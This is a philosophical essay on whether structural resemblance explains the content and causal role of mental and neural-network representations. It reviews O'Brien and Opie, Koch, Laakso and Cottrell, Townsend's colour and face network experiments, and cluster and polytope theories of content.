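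Suppose that a hidden-layer pattern represents red surfaces because it makes the network answer "red". Saying that the pattern represents red surfaces then doesn't explain the answer, since it only repeats that the pattern has this effect. If a vehicle's content consists in what the vehicle does, that content can't be the reason the vehicle does it. Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *Un argumento epifenomenalista contra las teorías de tipo output del contenido mental*, makes a similar objection to theories that fix content by a state's effects.

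The circularity argument is a problem for theories that explain a vehicle's content by what the vehicle goes on to do, such as functional-role theories, and the 2015 argument is a problem for theories that explain it by where the vehicle comes from. Teleosemantic theories use both factors, which may be why neither argument is decisive against them.

The earlier argument also creates a problem for the later one. O'Brien (2015) explains the mind's contact with the world by behavioural dispositions, which also help select what a vehicle represents. But the more these dispositions contribute to content, the less content can explain them.

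### Koch's commentary and O'Brien's reply

Anne-Kathrin Koch makes a similar point in *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, a commentary published alongside the 2015 paper. She first argues, however, that the three claims in O'Brien's puzzle are not strictly inconsistent. Psychology and neuroscience might both give true accounts of how a piece of behaviour came about, in vocabularies that do not translate into each other. Donald Davidson defended a view of this kind in 1970.

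A conflict appears only with further assumptions. One is causal closure, the principle that any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If the state of the brain is already enough to make an arm move, a separate mental cause could contribute only if the movement had two sufficient causes at once. Koch concludes that anyone who rules out such double causes must accept that mental properties can cause behaviour only if they reduce to physical properties of the brain.

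This matters because many physicalists accept causal closure but reject reduction. They think creatures with very different brains could share a belief, so the belief can't be identical with any one kind of brain state. O'Brien treats this as a separate problem about mental causation and sets it aside. If Koch is right, the puzzle about content can't be separated from that problem so easily. In his reply, *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, O'Brien acknowledges that Koch has brought out assumptions the original paper relies on, but he doesn't argue for them.

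Koch then accepts the assumptions and argues that O'Brien's solution does not need resemblance. A disposition can be an intrinsic property even though it concerns other things. A glass is fragile because of its own structure, whether or not anyone drops it. Similarly, a disposition to reach for apples can consist entirely in how a brain is built, yet still connect the person with an apple when one is present. If that is all there is to the relational character of content, dispositions are enough to account for it. Resemblance would be only indirectly relevant, by explaining how the dispositions arise.

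O'Brien takes the objection seriously and compares it with Dennett's position. Dennett also started from the idea that vehicles carry information only because of their role in a larger system, and concluded that patterns of behaviour determine what a creature's states represent. On this view, content is a product of cognition and can't be one of its causes. O'Brien wants to avoid this result, so he needs resemblance to play a role that dispositions can't.

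O'Brien answers that "interpretation isn't magic". The *Mona Lisa* makes people think of a dark-haired woman with a slight smile, and something about the painting must give it this effect. It has the effect partly because it looks like such a woman and viewers recognise the likeness. Mental vehicles likewise need some relation to their objects that explains how they produce the right dispositions.

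Peirce found three relations that can connect a public vehicle with its object: convention, causation and resemblance. O'Brien argues that only resemblance can do this for mental vehicles. He rules out convention by the naturalism constraint, since following a convention takes thought, and causation by the thermostat argument.

The reply shows that dispositions need explaining, which Koch had not denied. It's less clear that the explanation has to involve resemblance. People who look at the *Mona Lisa* notice what it resembles, but nothing in the brain looks at an activation pattern in this way. Other parts of the brain react to the pattern's physical form, and they would react the same way if that form resembled nothing outside the brain.

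### Whether resemblance does any causal work

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan says that representations are physically realised, which gives them causal powers, and that they also have content. One can easily credit the content with something the physical form has done. Nirshberg and Shapiro think O'Brien makes this mistake with the thermostat.

Their test uses an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, with other things held fixed, would change the second. Suppose someone glues the strip to a rigid material, so that it keeps the shape it had on a cold morning. The shape no longer corresponds to the temperature, but the circuit is still closed and the furnace still burns. Breaking the correspondence while keeping the curvature fixed makes no difference to the furnace. By this test, resemblance has no more causal power than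 the causal links that O'Brien called powerless.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, had already proposed a solution that distinguishes a system's actions from its success. They discuss the rat's hippocampus, a brain region in which certain cells are active when the rat is in particular places. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of the surroundings. If an experimenter distorted this pattern in a rat that had learned a maze, the rat should get worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the damage to the resemblance.

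The structure of the rat's brain does not by itself explain the rat's success, though a sceptic could object that it explains everything because the experimenter has changed only the brain. To see why it does not, consider the simplest possible maze, which has a single fork with food on one side, and suppose the rat's inner map places the food on the left or on the right.

| The map places the food | Food is on the left | Food is on the right |
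|---|---|---|
| On the left | Rat turns left and finds it | Rat turns left and misses it |
| On the right | Rat turns right and misses it | Rat turns right and finds it |

The map alone determines which way the rat turns. Whether the rat finds the food depends on how well the map matches the maze, so the map alone isn't enough to predict it. Changing the map from left to right helps the rat in one maze and harms it in the other, whereas improving the match helps in both. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the similarity itself is causally relevant to success, at least up to a point, since a map with too much detail would be inefficient to use.

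This is a good answer to the objection that resemblance explains nothing, but it doesn't give resemblance an advantage over its rivals. As Nirshberg and Shapiro point out, the same reasoning applies to a single cell in a frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes and makes the frog's tongue shoot out. The firing alone explains why the tongue moves. To explain why the frog gets a meal, we also have to mention that the cell fires when there are flies. A system needs some correspondence with the world to succeed, but an indicator like this cell could provide it.

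The original puzzle was also about behaviour, which is not quite the same thing as success. When the rat turns left, its brain causes the turn, whatever the maze is like. Someone who uses success to defend the causal role of content has changed what content is supposed to explain, from behaviour to success.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski agree with O'Brien that resemblance is important, but they regard the thermostat as a mere detector. They imagine a strip whose shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 17 degrees than its shape at 34. The shapes would no longer match the temperatures in an orderly way, but the thermostat could still work if the manufacturer wired each shape to the right furnace setting. If so, O'Brien's main example of content based on resemblance would not need the resemblance to work.

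Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the scrambled shapes would still resemble the temperatures, given a suitable key. That doesn't help O'Brien and Opie much, because their structural resemblance depends on physical relations among the vehicles, whereas a resemblance whose order comes from the wiring is functional.

The ordinary strip does have one advantage over the scrambled one. It bends steadily further as the room cools, so the owner of Dretske's thermostat can choose any temperature by sliding an adjustable contact. The scrambled strip would need new wiring for each setting. An orderly set of vehicles therefore lets a system adapt to new demands with a small change elsewhere. This claim is more modest than O'Brien's. It gives a reason why evolution or an engineer might favour vehicles that resemble their objects, but leaves open whether content *must* rest on resemblance.

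### Thinkers alike inside in different surroundings

Figdor says it is almost universally accepted that content which depends on a thinker's surroundings can't have causal powers in a classical computational model of the mind. Putnam's story of Twin Earth illustrates the difficulty. On this distant planet, the lakes and taps contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A thirsty woman on Earth has a double there who is the same as her on the inside, ignoring the water in their bodies. Both reach for a glass in exactly the same way. According to Putnam, one is thinking of water and the other of XYZ, but the difference has no effect on how their arms move.

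A defender of causal or function-based content can answer that content explains how an inner state came to control a movement. The woman's inner state makes her reach for the glass because, in her past, it was correlated with water, and water relieved her thirst. Her double's state has the same effect because it was correlated with XYZ. Although the two histories produced the same wiring, each still explains why that person has it. Similarly, a burn from a kettle is still the cause of a scar even if a burn from an iron would have left the same one.

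This also partly answers Bickhard's complaint about history. The connections that past flies helped to form are inside the frog, even though the flies themselves aren't. Similarly, the colour network's hidden-layer pattern for red surfaces leads to the answer "red" because of the weights leading out of the layer, and training gave those weights their values because patterns like that one occurred when the input came from red surfaces. Nirshberg and Shapiro likewise accept that, in both the frog and the thermostat, the correspondence explains why the part has its role in the system, although it doesn't itself cause each movement. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, also defends causal and informational theories against critics who deny that inner states contribute to behaviour *as representations*.

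This defence is harder to accept when a system has no history. In Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living man. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and reaches for glasses just as the man does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as a problem for any theory that bases content only on evolutionary history, and reports that Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. On such a view, content does not help explain Swampman's first action, even though his brain works exactly like the man's. O'Brien's requirement seems more attractive here, because whatever enables the man to respond to a glass of water also enables Swampman to do so.

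Twin Earth also poses a problem for resemblance theorists, though. The physical relations among one woman's brain states are the same as those among the other's, and water and XYZ play the same part in rain, rivers and thirst, so the states resemble facts about both liquids equally well. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins, but it is a picture of the one who stood in front of the camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, modern causal theories arose partly from dissatisfaction with similarity theories, and Dennis Stampe, who helped start them in 1977, discussed photographs in this connection.

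O'Brien could appeal to the women's dispositions to distinguish the contents of their thoughts, but this leads to a dilemma. If the dispositions are intrinsic to their brains, both women have the same ones, so their thoughts have the same content and Putnam's verdict is wrong. If one woman's disposition is towards water and the other's is towards XYZ, their thoughts can differ in content. But then the difference comes from outside their heads and has no effect on how their arms move, which is the same complaint that was made about causal theories.

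In his reply to Koch, O'Brien treats the mind's contact with the world as a capacity that the brain's intrinsic properties provide, which points towards the first option. Koch finds a further reason to take that option. If content depends on the relations among a whole set of vehicles, and those relations depend on the vehicles' intrinsic properties, then in a sense the brain does fix its contents collectively. But one of the three claims that produced the puzzle was that the brain doesn't fix its contents. Koch therefore suggests that O'Brien may have rejected the content causation problem rather than solved it.

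## How activation spaces are said to resemble a task domain, and the tests

The general argument for resemblance doesn't establish that trained networks contain the right kind of it. O'Brien and Opie think they do, for the following reasons:

1. Activation patterns are physical states, such as patterns of neural firing.
2. Distances in activation space describe physical relations among these states.
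3. After training, these relations mirror relations among the things in the task domain.
4. The patterns therefore structurally resemble the task domain, which justifies treating them as representations of it.

It is easy to accept that patterns are physical states in a brain, although most artificial networks run on digital computers, which complicates matters.

Distance is less straightforward, because there is more than one way to measure how different two patterns are. Suppose a layer with two units produces the patterns (0, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). The straight-line distance from (0, 0) is 0.85 to (0.6, 0.6) and 1 to (0, 1), so (0.6, 0.6) is closer. If we instead add up the differences in the two units' activity, the distances are 1.2 and 1, so (0, 1) is closer. Both measures describe real physical differences. Researchers who study small networks usually choose the straight-line distance,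 but nothing physical about the patterns makes it the right choice.

The claim about mirroring is the one that needs evidence from actual networks. Most connectionists already accept the weaker claim that a trained hidden layer puts different categories into separate regions of activation space, and that the network sorts its inputs correctly because of this. O'Brien and Opie also claim that the arrangement of these regions mirrors the similarities between the categories. A hidden layer could keep red, orange and blue apart without this mirroring, for example by placing orange no nearer to red than to blue.

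### Cottrell's face network

O'Brien and Opie's main example in their 2004 chapter was a face-recognition network from Garrison Cottrell's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. The philosopher Paul Churchland had made it well known in his field with a 1996 book, *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*. The network has 4,096 input units, one for each point in a 64-by-64 grid of grey levels. One of its eight output units distinguishes faces from other pictures, two indicate male or female, and five give a code that serves as the person's name.

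The training set contained 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without a face. Townsend, citing Churchland's account, reports that the network classified all of these correctly and identified the same people in 98% of new photographs. With entirely unfamiliar pictures, it always distinguished faces from non-faces and got the person's gender right about 80% of the time.

Accounts of the hidden layer's size differ. Townsend gives it 256 units when describing Churchland's version, but 80 when explaining how Cottrell's team trained the network. *EMPATH*, a later paper by Cottrell and Metcalfe, describes a successor with the same number of inputs and 40 hidden units. The original probably had 80, since that figure comes from the account of its training and Townsend later built networks with 80 hidden units to match it.

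In the hidden layer's activation space, faces occupy one region and other pictures occupy another. The face region has a male part and a female part, and each person has a smaller region within one of these. Churchland averaged the patterns in a region to find its prototype, the point most typical of the category. A pattern halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponds to a face of ambiguous gender. O'Brien and Opie pointed out that photographs of the same person produce patterns close together, and held that the distances between different people's patterns reflect how much their faces differ.

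The way the network learned affects how strong this evidence is. Fleming and Cottrell (1990), in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*, first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns only to reproduce each picture at its output after compressing it in a much smaller hidden layer. They then fed the hidden layer's patterns into a separate one-layer network, which they trained to give names and genders. The hidden layer therefore did not learn its division by gender from gender labels, although Townsend sometimes writes as if it did. The successor network's hidden layer also learned only to compress pictures, and a classifier that used its patterns got the gender right in all 160 training photographs and the identity right in 99% of them.

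This counts in favour of O'Brien and Opie, because nobody trained the network to produce this structure. But training a network to reproduce pictures would tend to preserve the differences between them. Two photographs of one person probably have more grey levels in common than photographs of two different people, and hairstyles alone could separate many of the men from the women. The hidden layer may therefore resemble a set of photographs more than a set of faces. Comparing the distances between hidden-layer patterns with the distances between the raw pictures would be one way to test this.

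### Content as relative position

In his early work, Churchland treated each axis of activation space as a property. If the first hidden unit registered the width of a face and the second the length of its nose, the pattern (0.9, 0.2) would represent a wide face with a short nose. Two patterns would have the same content if they had the same values on the same axes.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticized this view in their 1992 book *Holism*. People can share a thought even though no two brains have the same wiring, so a theory of content has to explain how different networks can represent the same thing. If content is a position in a space, two networks can share contents only if they have the same space, which requires their axes to stand for the same properties. Fodor and Lepore called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again", because the theory was supposed to explain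 what makes two things stand for the same property.

In 1998, Churchland proposed instead that a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the other patterns, and no longer on the axes of the space. Churchland imagined networks that sort faces into four families. In each network, lines joining the four families' prototypes form a solid shape. On this account, two networks represent the families alike if one shape can be moved and turned to fit the other. Churchland expected that such shapes would usually fit in only one way.

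Similarity between networks is close to what O'Brien and Opie's theory describes, but they explicitly require the arrangement of patterns to match the task domain. Two networks could match each other while both misrepresent that domain, so a comparison between networks can test the theory only indirectly. If networks that do the same task all resemble the same domain in the same respects, they should resemble each other.

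### Laakso and Cottrell's method

Churchland's new account needed a way to measure whether two networks have the same arrangement of patterns. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, provided one and tried it on networks that name colours. (Their better-known journal article on the subject followed in 2000.)

The method begins with a set of $m$ inputs, which the experimenter gives to both networks. The experimenter records each network's hidden-layer pattern for every input and calculates the straight-line distance between every pair of patterns within each network. This gives each network a list of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The last step is to calculate the correlation between the two lists:

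$$r=\frac{\sum_k (d_k-\bar d)(e_k-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k-\bar d)^2\,\sum_k (e_k-\bar e)^2}}$$

Here $d_k$ and $e_k$ are the distances between the $k$th pair of patterns in the two networks, and $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are their averages. The result is 1 if the distances rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if pairs that are close in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

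For example, the patterns in the earlier two-unit network are 0.28 apart for red and orange, 0.85 for orange and blue, and 1.13 for red and blue. A three-unit network produces (0.1, 0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) for red, orange and blue, with distances of 0.30, 0.88 and 1.17. The correlation between the two sets of distances is almost exactly 1, although the networks have different numbers of units. Swapping the three-unit network's patterns for orange and blue would lower the correlation to −0.93.

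The calculation uses only the distances between patterns, so shifting, rotating or mirroring all of one network's patterns doesn't change the result. Spreading them over a larger area doesn't change it either. The experimenter never has to work out what any unit stands for, and Laakso and Cottrell use this to answer Fodor and Lepore. They accept that a pattern's content depends on its relations to other patterns, but deny that this makes it impossible to compare contents across networks.

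### The colour network and its results

The inputs were reflectance spectra of coloured cards from the *Munsell Book of Color*. Each spectrum lists how strongly a card reflects light at 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. The network that O'Brien and Opie describe has one input unit for each wavelength, three hidden units, and five output units for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. It learned from 523 spectra and named more than 90% of them correctly. O'Brien and Opie trained their own series of such networks and found that in each one, flat planes could separate the regions of activation space for different colours.

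Laakso and Cottrell wanted to know whether networks with different "senses" would develop similar hidden layers. In their first experiment, they shortened each spectrum to 12 numbers. Some networks received these numbers as ordinary decimals, some in binary code, and some as small humps of activity spread across several units. All the networks had three hidden units. Correlations between networks with the same kind of input but different starting weights were above 0.87, and correlations between networks with different kinds of input were still above 0.8.

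The agreement between different "senses" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs were already alike. Distances among the hump inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with distances among the decimal inputs. The binary version is a better test, because its input distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of each of the other versions.

A fourth kind of input gave the network only the three digits of a card's number, without its spectrum. Laakso and Cottrell numbered the cards from 1 to 627, with the reds first, then the yellows, and so on. Card 459 became (0.4, 0.5, 0.9), which is close to card 458 but far from card 460, at (0.4, 0.6, 0.0). Networks given this input agreed somewhat less with networks given the other kinds. In a second experiment, with hidden layers of various sizes and less training, the correlation between networks that received card numbers and networks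 that received spectra was only about 0.3.

Laakso and Cottrell think the shorter training probably explains this low figure. But after the same shortened training, the networks within each group arranged their patterns very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.93 for both kinds of input among hidden layers with 3 to 10 units. Networks can therefore learn to give the same cards the same five names and still arrange their patterns differently, depending on the information they receive. This makes it hard to say that the task alone determines the arrangement.

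O'Brien and Opie say that distances between hidden-layer patterns correspond to similarities and differences among the reflectance spectra. In the same experiments, however, Laakso and Cottrell found a correlation of only about 0.23 between hidden-layer and input distances for networks that received full spectra. The hidden-layer patterns grouped colours much as people do, but the spectra did not group well by colour. It would be more accurate to say that the hidden layer resembles colours as people classify them. The task domain would then depend partly on the human judgements that supplied the labels.

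The method also assumes that the experimenter knows which patterns to pair. The red pattern in one network is paired with the red pattern in the other because a red card produced both. A causal link therefore helps identify contents, even though the measurement uses only relations. In 2003, Garzón raised the related objection that the method requires both networks to receive the same inputs, while people share concepts without ever having seen the same examples.

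A study of brain scans suggests that relations can sometimes also be used to pair brain activity with stimuli. As Townsend reports, Raizada and Connolly (2012) measured how similar a person's brain activity was for each pair of eight categories of stimulus, without labelling the categories. They then tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight labels and chose the one that best matched the average similarities for other people. Across six people, this gave the right label in 44 of 48 cases. The experimenters still had to know which eight categories to choose from, so the result doesn't show that a domain can be identified from relations alone.

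### Townsend's 660 colour networks

Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, with similar results, and then measured how well a hidden layer matches its task domain, which neither Churchland nor O'Brien and Opie did.

The Munsell system describes a colour by its hue, lightness and saturation, or strength. Townsend trained separate groups of networks to identify each property from the same spectra, using two data sets. One had 627 spectra with 61 measurements each, and the other had 1,269 spectra with 421 measurements each. The three tasks and two data sets gave six groups, with 660 networks in total and hidden layers of 2 to 25 units. On spectra not used in training, the hue and lightness networks were at least 97% accurate. The saturation networks were 81% accurate with the smaller data set and 87% with the larger one.

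Townsend compared distances in three ways. The first used the patterns for all the spectra, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. The second used only the average pattern for each category, so a network that sorted five hues had five points. The third used the patterns within a single category, such as the various reds. Using averages helps with Garzón's objection, because two networks can each have an average pattern for red without having seen the same reds.

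The table gives the average correlations, with the figure for the smaller data set first in each cell. The last column compares each network's category averages with an independent description of the task. For hue, Townsend placed the categories at equal intervals around a circle, and for lightness and saturation used the categories' numerical values on the Munsell scales.

| Task | Between networks: all patterns | Between networks: category averages | Between networks: within categories | Network and task: category averages |
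|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.89, 0.97 |
| Lightness | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.97 |

Networks that did the same task agreed closely in how they arranged the categories, and less closely in how they arranged the members of a category. Networks that did different tasks with the same spectra agreed much less, so training had evidently done more than copy the arrangement of the inputs. Over all patterns, the correlation was 0.07 to 0.17 between hue and lightness networks, 0.33 to 0.37 between lightness and saturation networks, and 0.40 to 0.57 between hue and saturation networks.

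Townsend also compared the networks with positions in the full Munsell colour space, which combines all three properties. Over all patterns, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. The lightness networks scored lowest, as expected if the arrangement depends on the task. A strong red and a strong blue-green of equal lightness are on opposite sides of the colour space, but a lightness network needs to respond to them in the same way.

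Another comparison is relevant to the worry about holism, which is that if a pattern's content depends on its relations to all the others, learning new categories might change the content of the old ones. The smaller data set had five hues, and the larger set added five intermediate ones, such as yellow-red. When Townsend compared the average patterns for the five shared hues, the correlation between the two groups of networks was 0.90. In this case at least, the networks that distinguished more hues had much the same relations among the original five.

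### How much the training explains

The category averages already resemble each other in the input, before they reach the hidden layer, so the correlations between networks and tasks are weaker support for O'Brien and Opie than they appear to be. When Townsend averaged the input spectra for each category and compared these averages with those at the hidden layer, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.88. Averaging brings the task's categories into the comparison, because the experimenter uses the labels to decide which spectra to average.

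Townsend does not report how well the averaged spectra match the task by themselves, but the other figures set limits on it. If list A has a correlation of $r_{AB}$ with list B, and B has a correlation of $r_{BC}$ with C, then the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

For the ten-hue networks, averages at the input correlated 0.81 with averages at the hidden layer, and the hidden layer correlated 0.97 with the circle of hues. The correlation between the averaged spectra and the circle must therefore be between about 0.64 and 0.93. This range is approximate because the published figures are averages over many networks. The hidden layer matches the circle better than the spectra do, but the difference could be small or large. For lightness in the smaller set of data, the same calculation gives a correlation of at least 0.67,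 which is unsurprising because lighter cards reflect more light.

The desired output for each category was a 1 on that category's unit and 0 on all the rest, so the labels contained no information about which categories are more alike. Any information that orange-red is closer to red than to blue had to come from the spectra. It would be useful to measure the same correlations in networks with random, untrained weights, because even these tend to give similar patterns for similar inputs. Subtracting that baseline would give a fairer estimate of what training adds.

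The five-hue test is also limited, because the ten distances between five equally spaced points on a circle take only two values. Neighbouring hues are all the same distance apart, and all other pairs are about 1.6 times as far apart. The correlation of 0.89 therefore means little more than that networks usually put neighbouring hues closer together than other hues. Five hues can go around a circle in only 12 different orders, so a network would get the right one by luck one time in 12.

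Training 120 networks doesn't remove this difficulty, because they all used the same five hues and spectra. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) presents methods for checking whether such results would hold for new stimuli as well as new subjects, but five categories give such a check little data. The ten-hue networks provide much better evidence. Ten hues have 45 distances with five different values, and 181,440 possible orders around the circle, yet the correlation was 0.97.

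Together, the results support the claim that when people order some categories by similarity, and the inputs contain information about that order, small networks tend to reproduce it among their category averages. This is a structural resemblance in O'Brien and Opie's sense if we grant that the distances between those averages describe physical differences.

### Face networks that agree on little except identity

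Townsend's face networks gave a less favourable result. These networks learned to identify people in two collections of photographs, one with 10 people and the other with 15. Unlike Cottrell's, they learned directly from the names. Some had 80 hidden units and the others had between 5 and 25. Both groups identified over 98% of the training photographs correctly.

| Comparison between networks | 80 hidden units | 5 to 25 hidden units |
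|---|---|---|
| All patterns | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.74 |
| Category averages | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Within categories | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.08, 0.23 |

In each pair, the 10-person collection comes first. The smaller networks agreed quite well over all patterns, but their arrangements of the different people had almost nothing in common. One network might put Ann close to Ben and far from Cal, while another did the reverse, yet both would recognise all three.

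The high correlation over all patterns is misleading because every successful network places two photographs of one person close together and usually places photographs of two people further apart. The 10-person collection has 80 photographs and 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person twice. If two networks both gave those 280 pairs small distances and the rest large ones, Laakso and Cottrell's measure would be high even if the large distances varied at random. The measure can therefore be high simply because the networks separate the categories, which is the weaker claim that most connectionists already accept. This may also explain some of the agreement among colour networks over all patterns, but it can't explain the agreement among their category averages.

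The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. In 1998 Churchland suggested another measure, which takes the difference between each pair of corresponding distances, divides it by their sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. When Townsend applied it to the category averages of the smaller face networks, it gave 0.94 and 0.93 instead of 0.07. Suppose the distances between three people are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one network and 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Churchland's measure gives 0.93 because each distance is nearly the same in both networks, but the correlation is −1 because the small differences among the distances go in opposite directions.

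Townsend prefers the correlation because it is sensitive to which people are closer together. Researchers have since proposed many more measures. Neuroscientists now compare brains with artificial networks using representational similarity analysis, which is closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's method. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with too many competing methods and no agreement on what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similar distances can mislead researchers about how the systems work.

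The smaller face networks are a problem for the view that relative position determines content. On that view, Ann's pattern in one network has a different content from her pattern in another, although both lead to the right name. A defender could reply that each network's arrangement mirrors some relation among faces, perhaps nose length in one and forehead height in another. But with enough relations to choose from, almost any arrangement would mirror one of them, and nothing in the training favoured one relation over another.

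Townsend suggests that the smaller networks may have lacked the capacity to capture relations they weren't trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, since colour networks with equally small hidden layers captured such relations easily. Another possibility is more favourable to O'Brien and Opie. Hues have an obvious order, but ten people may all be about equally different from each other. A network that resembled such a domain would place its category averages at nearly equal distances from each other, and the small remaining differences would be accidental. That would produce both the high score on Churchland's measure and the correlation near zero. It wouldn't explain why the 80-unit networks agreed with each other, though they may have picked up finer similarities among the photographs.

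It's also unclear whether people would recognise those finer similarities. Townsend looked at the pairs of people whose average patterns were closest together and furthest apart in one of the 80-unit networks, and doubted that viewers would agree with the ranking. Asking viewers to judge the faces would be an easy way to find out.

### Clusters and polytopes

Two other theories explain the content of hidden-layer patterns without using the relations between regions. Both fit the smaller face networks well.

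Shea proposed the first in a 2007 article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*. Shea's vehicles are clusters, groups of patterns that are close to each other and far from the rest. A cluster represents the category that correlates with it most reliably. If photographs of Ann produce one cluster, that cluster represents Ann, wherever Ben's cluster is. This avoids the problem of holism, because clusters in two networks have the same content if the same inputs activate them, even if the networks share no other clusters.

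Shea chose clusters because they help explain how a network handles new inputs. A new photograph of Ann may have a grey-level pattern unlike any in the training set, but if it produces a hidden-layer pattern in Ann's cluster, the rest of the network will respond to it as it does to the training photographs of her. Clusters can be hard to tell apart, however. Townsend found that the patterns in small colour networks crowd into the corners and along the edges of activation space, with no clear gap between some neighbouring groups.

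Feraz Azhar's 2016 article, *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, draws the boundaries more exactly. A polytope is a region with flat sides. Suppose an output unit multiplies the activations of two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, by weights of 2 and 3, then adds 0.3. It gives one answer when $2h_1+3h_2+0.3$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so the line where the sum is zero divides activation space into two regions. The weights determine this boundary, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how close together the patterns are.

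Azhar then assigns each region the category that contributes most to the information it carries. The contribution of category $x$ to region $y$ is

$$p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that an input belongs to $x$ and its pattern falls in $y$. Suppose a network receives five triangles and five circles, and one region contains the patterns for all five triangles and one stray circle. The triangles contribute 0.37 bits and the circle −0.16, so the region represents triangles. The stray circle produces a pattern that represents it as a triangle, which gives the theory a simple account of error.

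Townsend, who credits the point to Opie, objects that a network processes one activation pattern at a time, not a whole region. Shea and Azhar could answer that every pattern in a region has the same content, but then they would have to ignore the differences between those patterns. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, the patterns for a typical red and a slightly orange red can have different contents even if the network classifies both as "red".

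Townsend thinks the colour results favour resemblance, because clusters and polytopes leave out the consistent relations between categories and the moderately consistent relations within them. But Shea and Azhar can accept that these relations exist, since they deny only that the relations determine content. Similar spectra tend to produce similar patterns in any smoothly varying network, so some agreement within categories would be likely even if the differences between one red and another represented nothing.

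To decide between the theories, we would need cases in which the relations between patterns change but the regions still work. For example, if we double the activation of one hidden unit for every input and halve the weights leading out of it, each output unit receives exactly the same signal as before, so the network gives the same answers. But the order of distances can change. A pattern that differed from (0, 0) by 0.6 on the doubled unit used to be closer to (0, 0) than one that differed by 0.9 on the other unit. Now it differs by 1.2 and is further away. The network's answers therefore depend on where the patterns are in relation to the outgoing weights, which is what Azhar's regions describe, and not on distances alone.

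O'Brien and Opie could fairly reply that this changes two things at once, and that a real brain has only the weights it has. If so, the network's mistakes may be better evidence. Townsend's saturation networks got 13 to 19% of new spectra wrong. If relations between categories affect what the network does, it should mistake a saturation level of 6 for 8 more often than for 12. In a small precedent, the makers of Cottrell's successor network compared its errors in naming emotions with those of ten people. The errors partly matched the human pattern, but they also included confusions between several emotions that people kept apart.

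A stronger test would check whether the relations help the network perform a task. An experimenter could freeze the hidden layer of a trained colour network and add an output unit that must learn to rate how similar two colours are, or to identify a hue between two familiar ones. If the unit learned quickly from the existing arrangement of clusters, but slowly when the arrangement was scrambled and the clusters were kept separate, then relative position would help to explain an ability that clusters and polytopes could not explain by themselves.

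None of Townsend's colour networks had such a unit. They only had to name categories, and Townsend calls the further relations "unexploited" content, a term from Robert Cummins, because the information is there but the networks don't explicitly use it. This is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's argument for resemblance, which assumed that content must help to explain behaviour. In Shea's later work, a structural resemblance counts as a representation only if the system uses it. By that standard, the order of the hues in these hidden layers would be a real resemblance that does not yet represent anything.

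## Connection weights, analog computation and digital simulation

A network's weights determine which activation patterns its hidden layer produces. O'Brien and Opie therefore came to think that connectionists who find content only in these patterns can't show that networks compute. They argued that the weights, like the patterns, represent the task domain by structural resemblance.

### Computation shaped by content

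The argument depends on what counts as computation, and O'Brien and Opie reject two popular definitions. On the classical definition, computing means manipulating symbols by rules that respond only to the symbols' form. They think this is too narrow, because people have long computed by analog means. For example, someone can find how far a car has gone by plotting its speed against time and measuring the area under the curve, which isn't a symbol.

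On the other definition, a system computes if its physical states map onto the steps of some function. O'Brien and Opie think this is too broad, because every system that obeys physical laws would qualify, including an intestine. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that digestion implements some computation but denies that this is what makes it digestion. He thinks a cognitive system, by contrast, is cognitive because of the computation it implements. O'Brien and Opie reply that cognitive scientists adopted the concept of computation to explain what is special about intelligent systems, which it can't do if everything computes.

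O'Brien and Opie define computations as causal processes that involve representational vehicles, whose contents shape the course of the process. They leave "shape" vague on purpose, because content can influence processing in different ways. The circuits of a digital computer respond only to voltages, but a programmer has chosen the rules so that the results make sense under the intended interpretation. In an analog computer, the vehicles resemble what they represent, and this resemblance drives the processing.

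Chalmers objects that Turing defined his machines without mentioning meaning. A machine that manipulates meaningless marks according to a table of rules is still a Turing machine. O'Brien and Opie answer that computer scientists design formal systems to respect an interpretation. This is true of useful programs, but it doesn't show that a pointless program computes nothing. Their definition of computation works better as a proposal about the kind of computation that could explain intelligence than as an account of what computer scientists mean by the word.

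### Why the hidden layer is not enough

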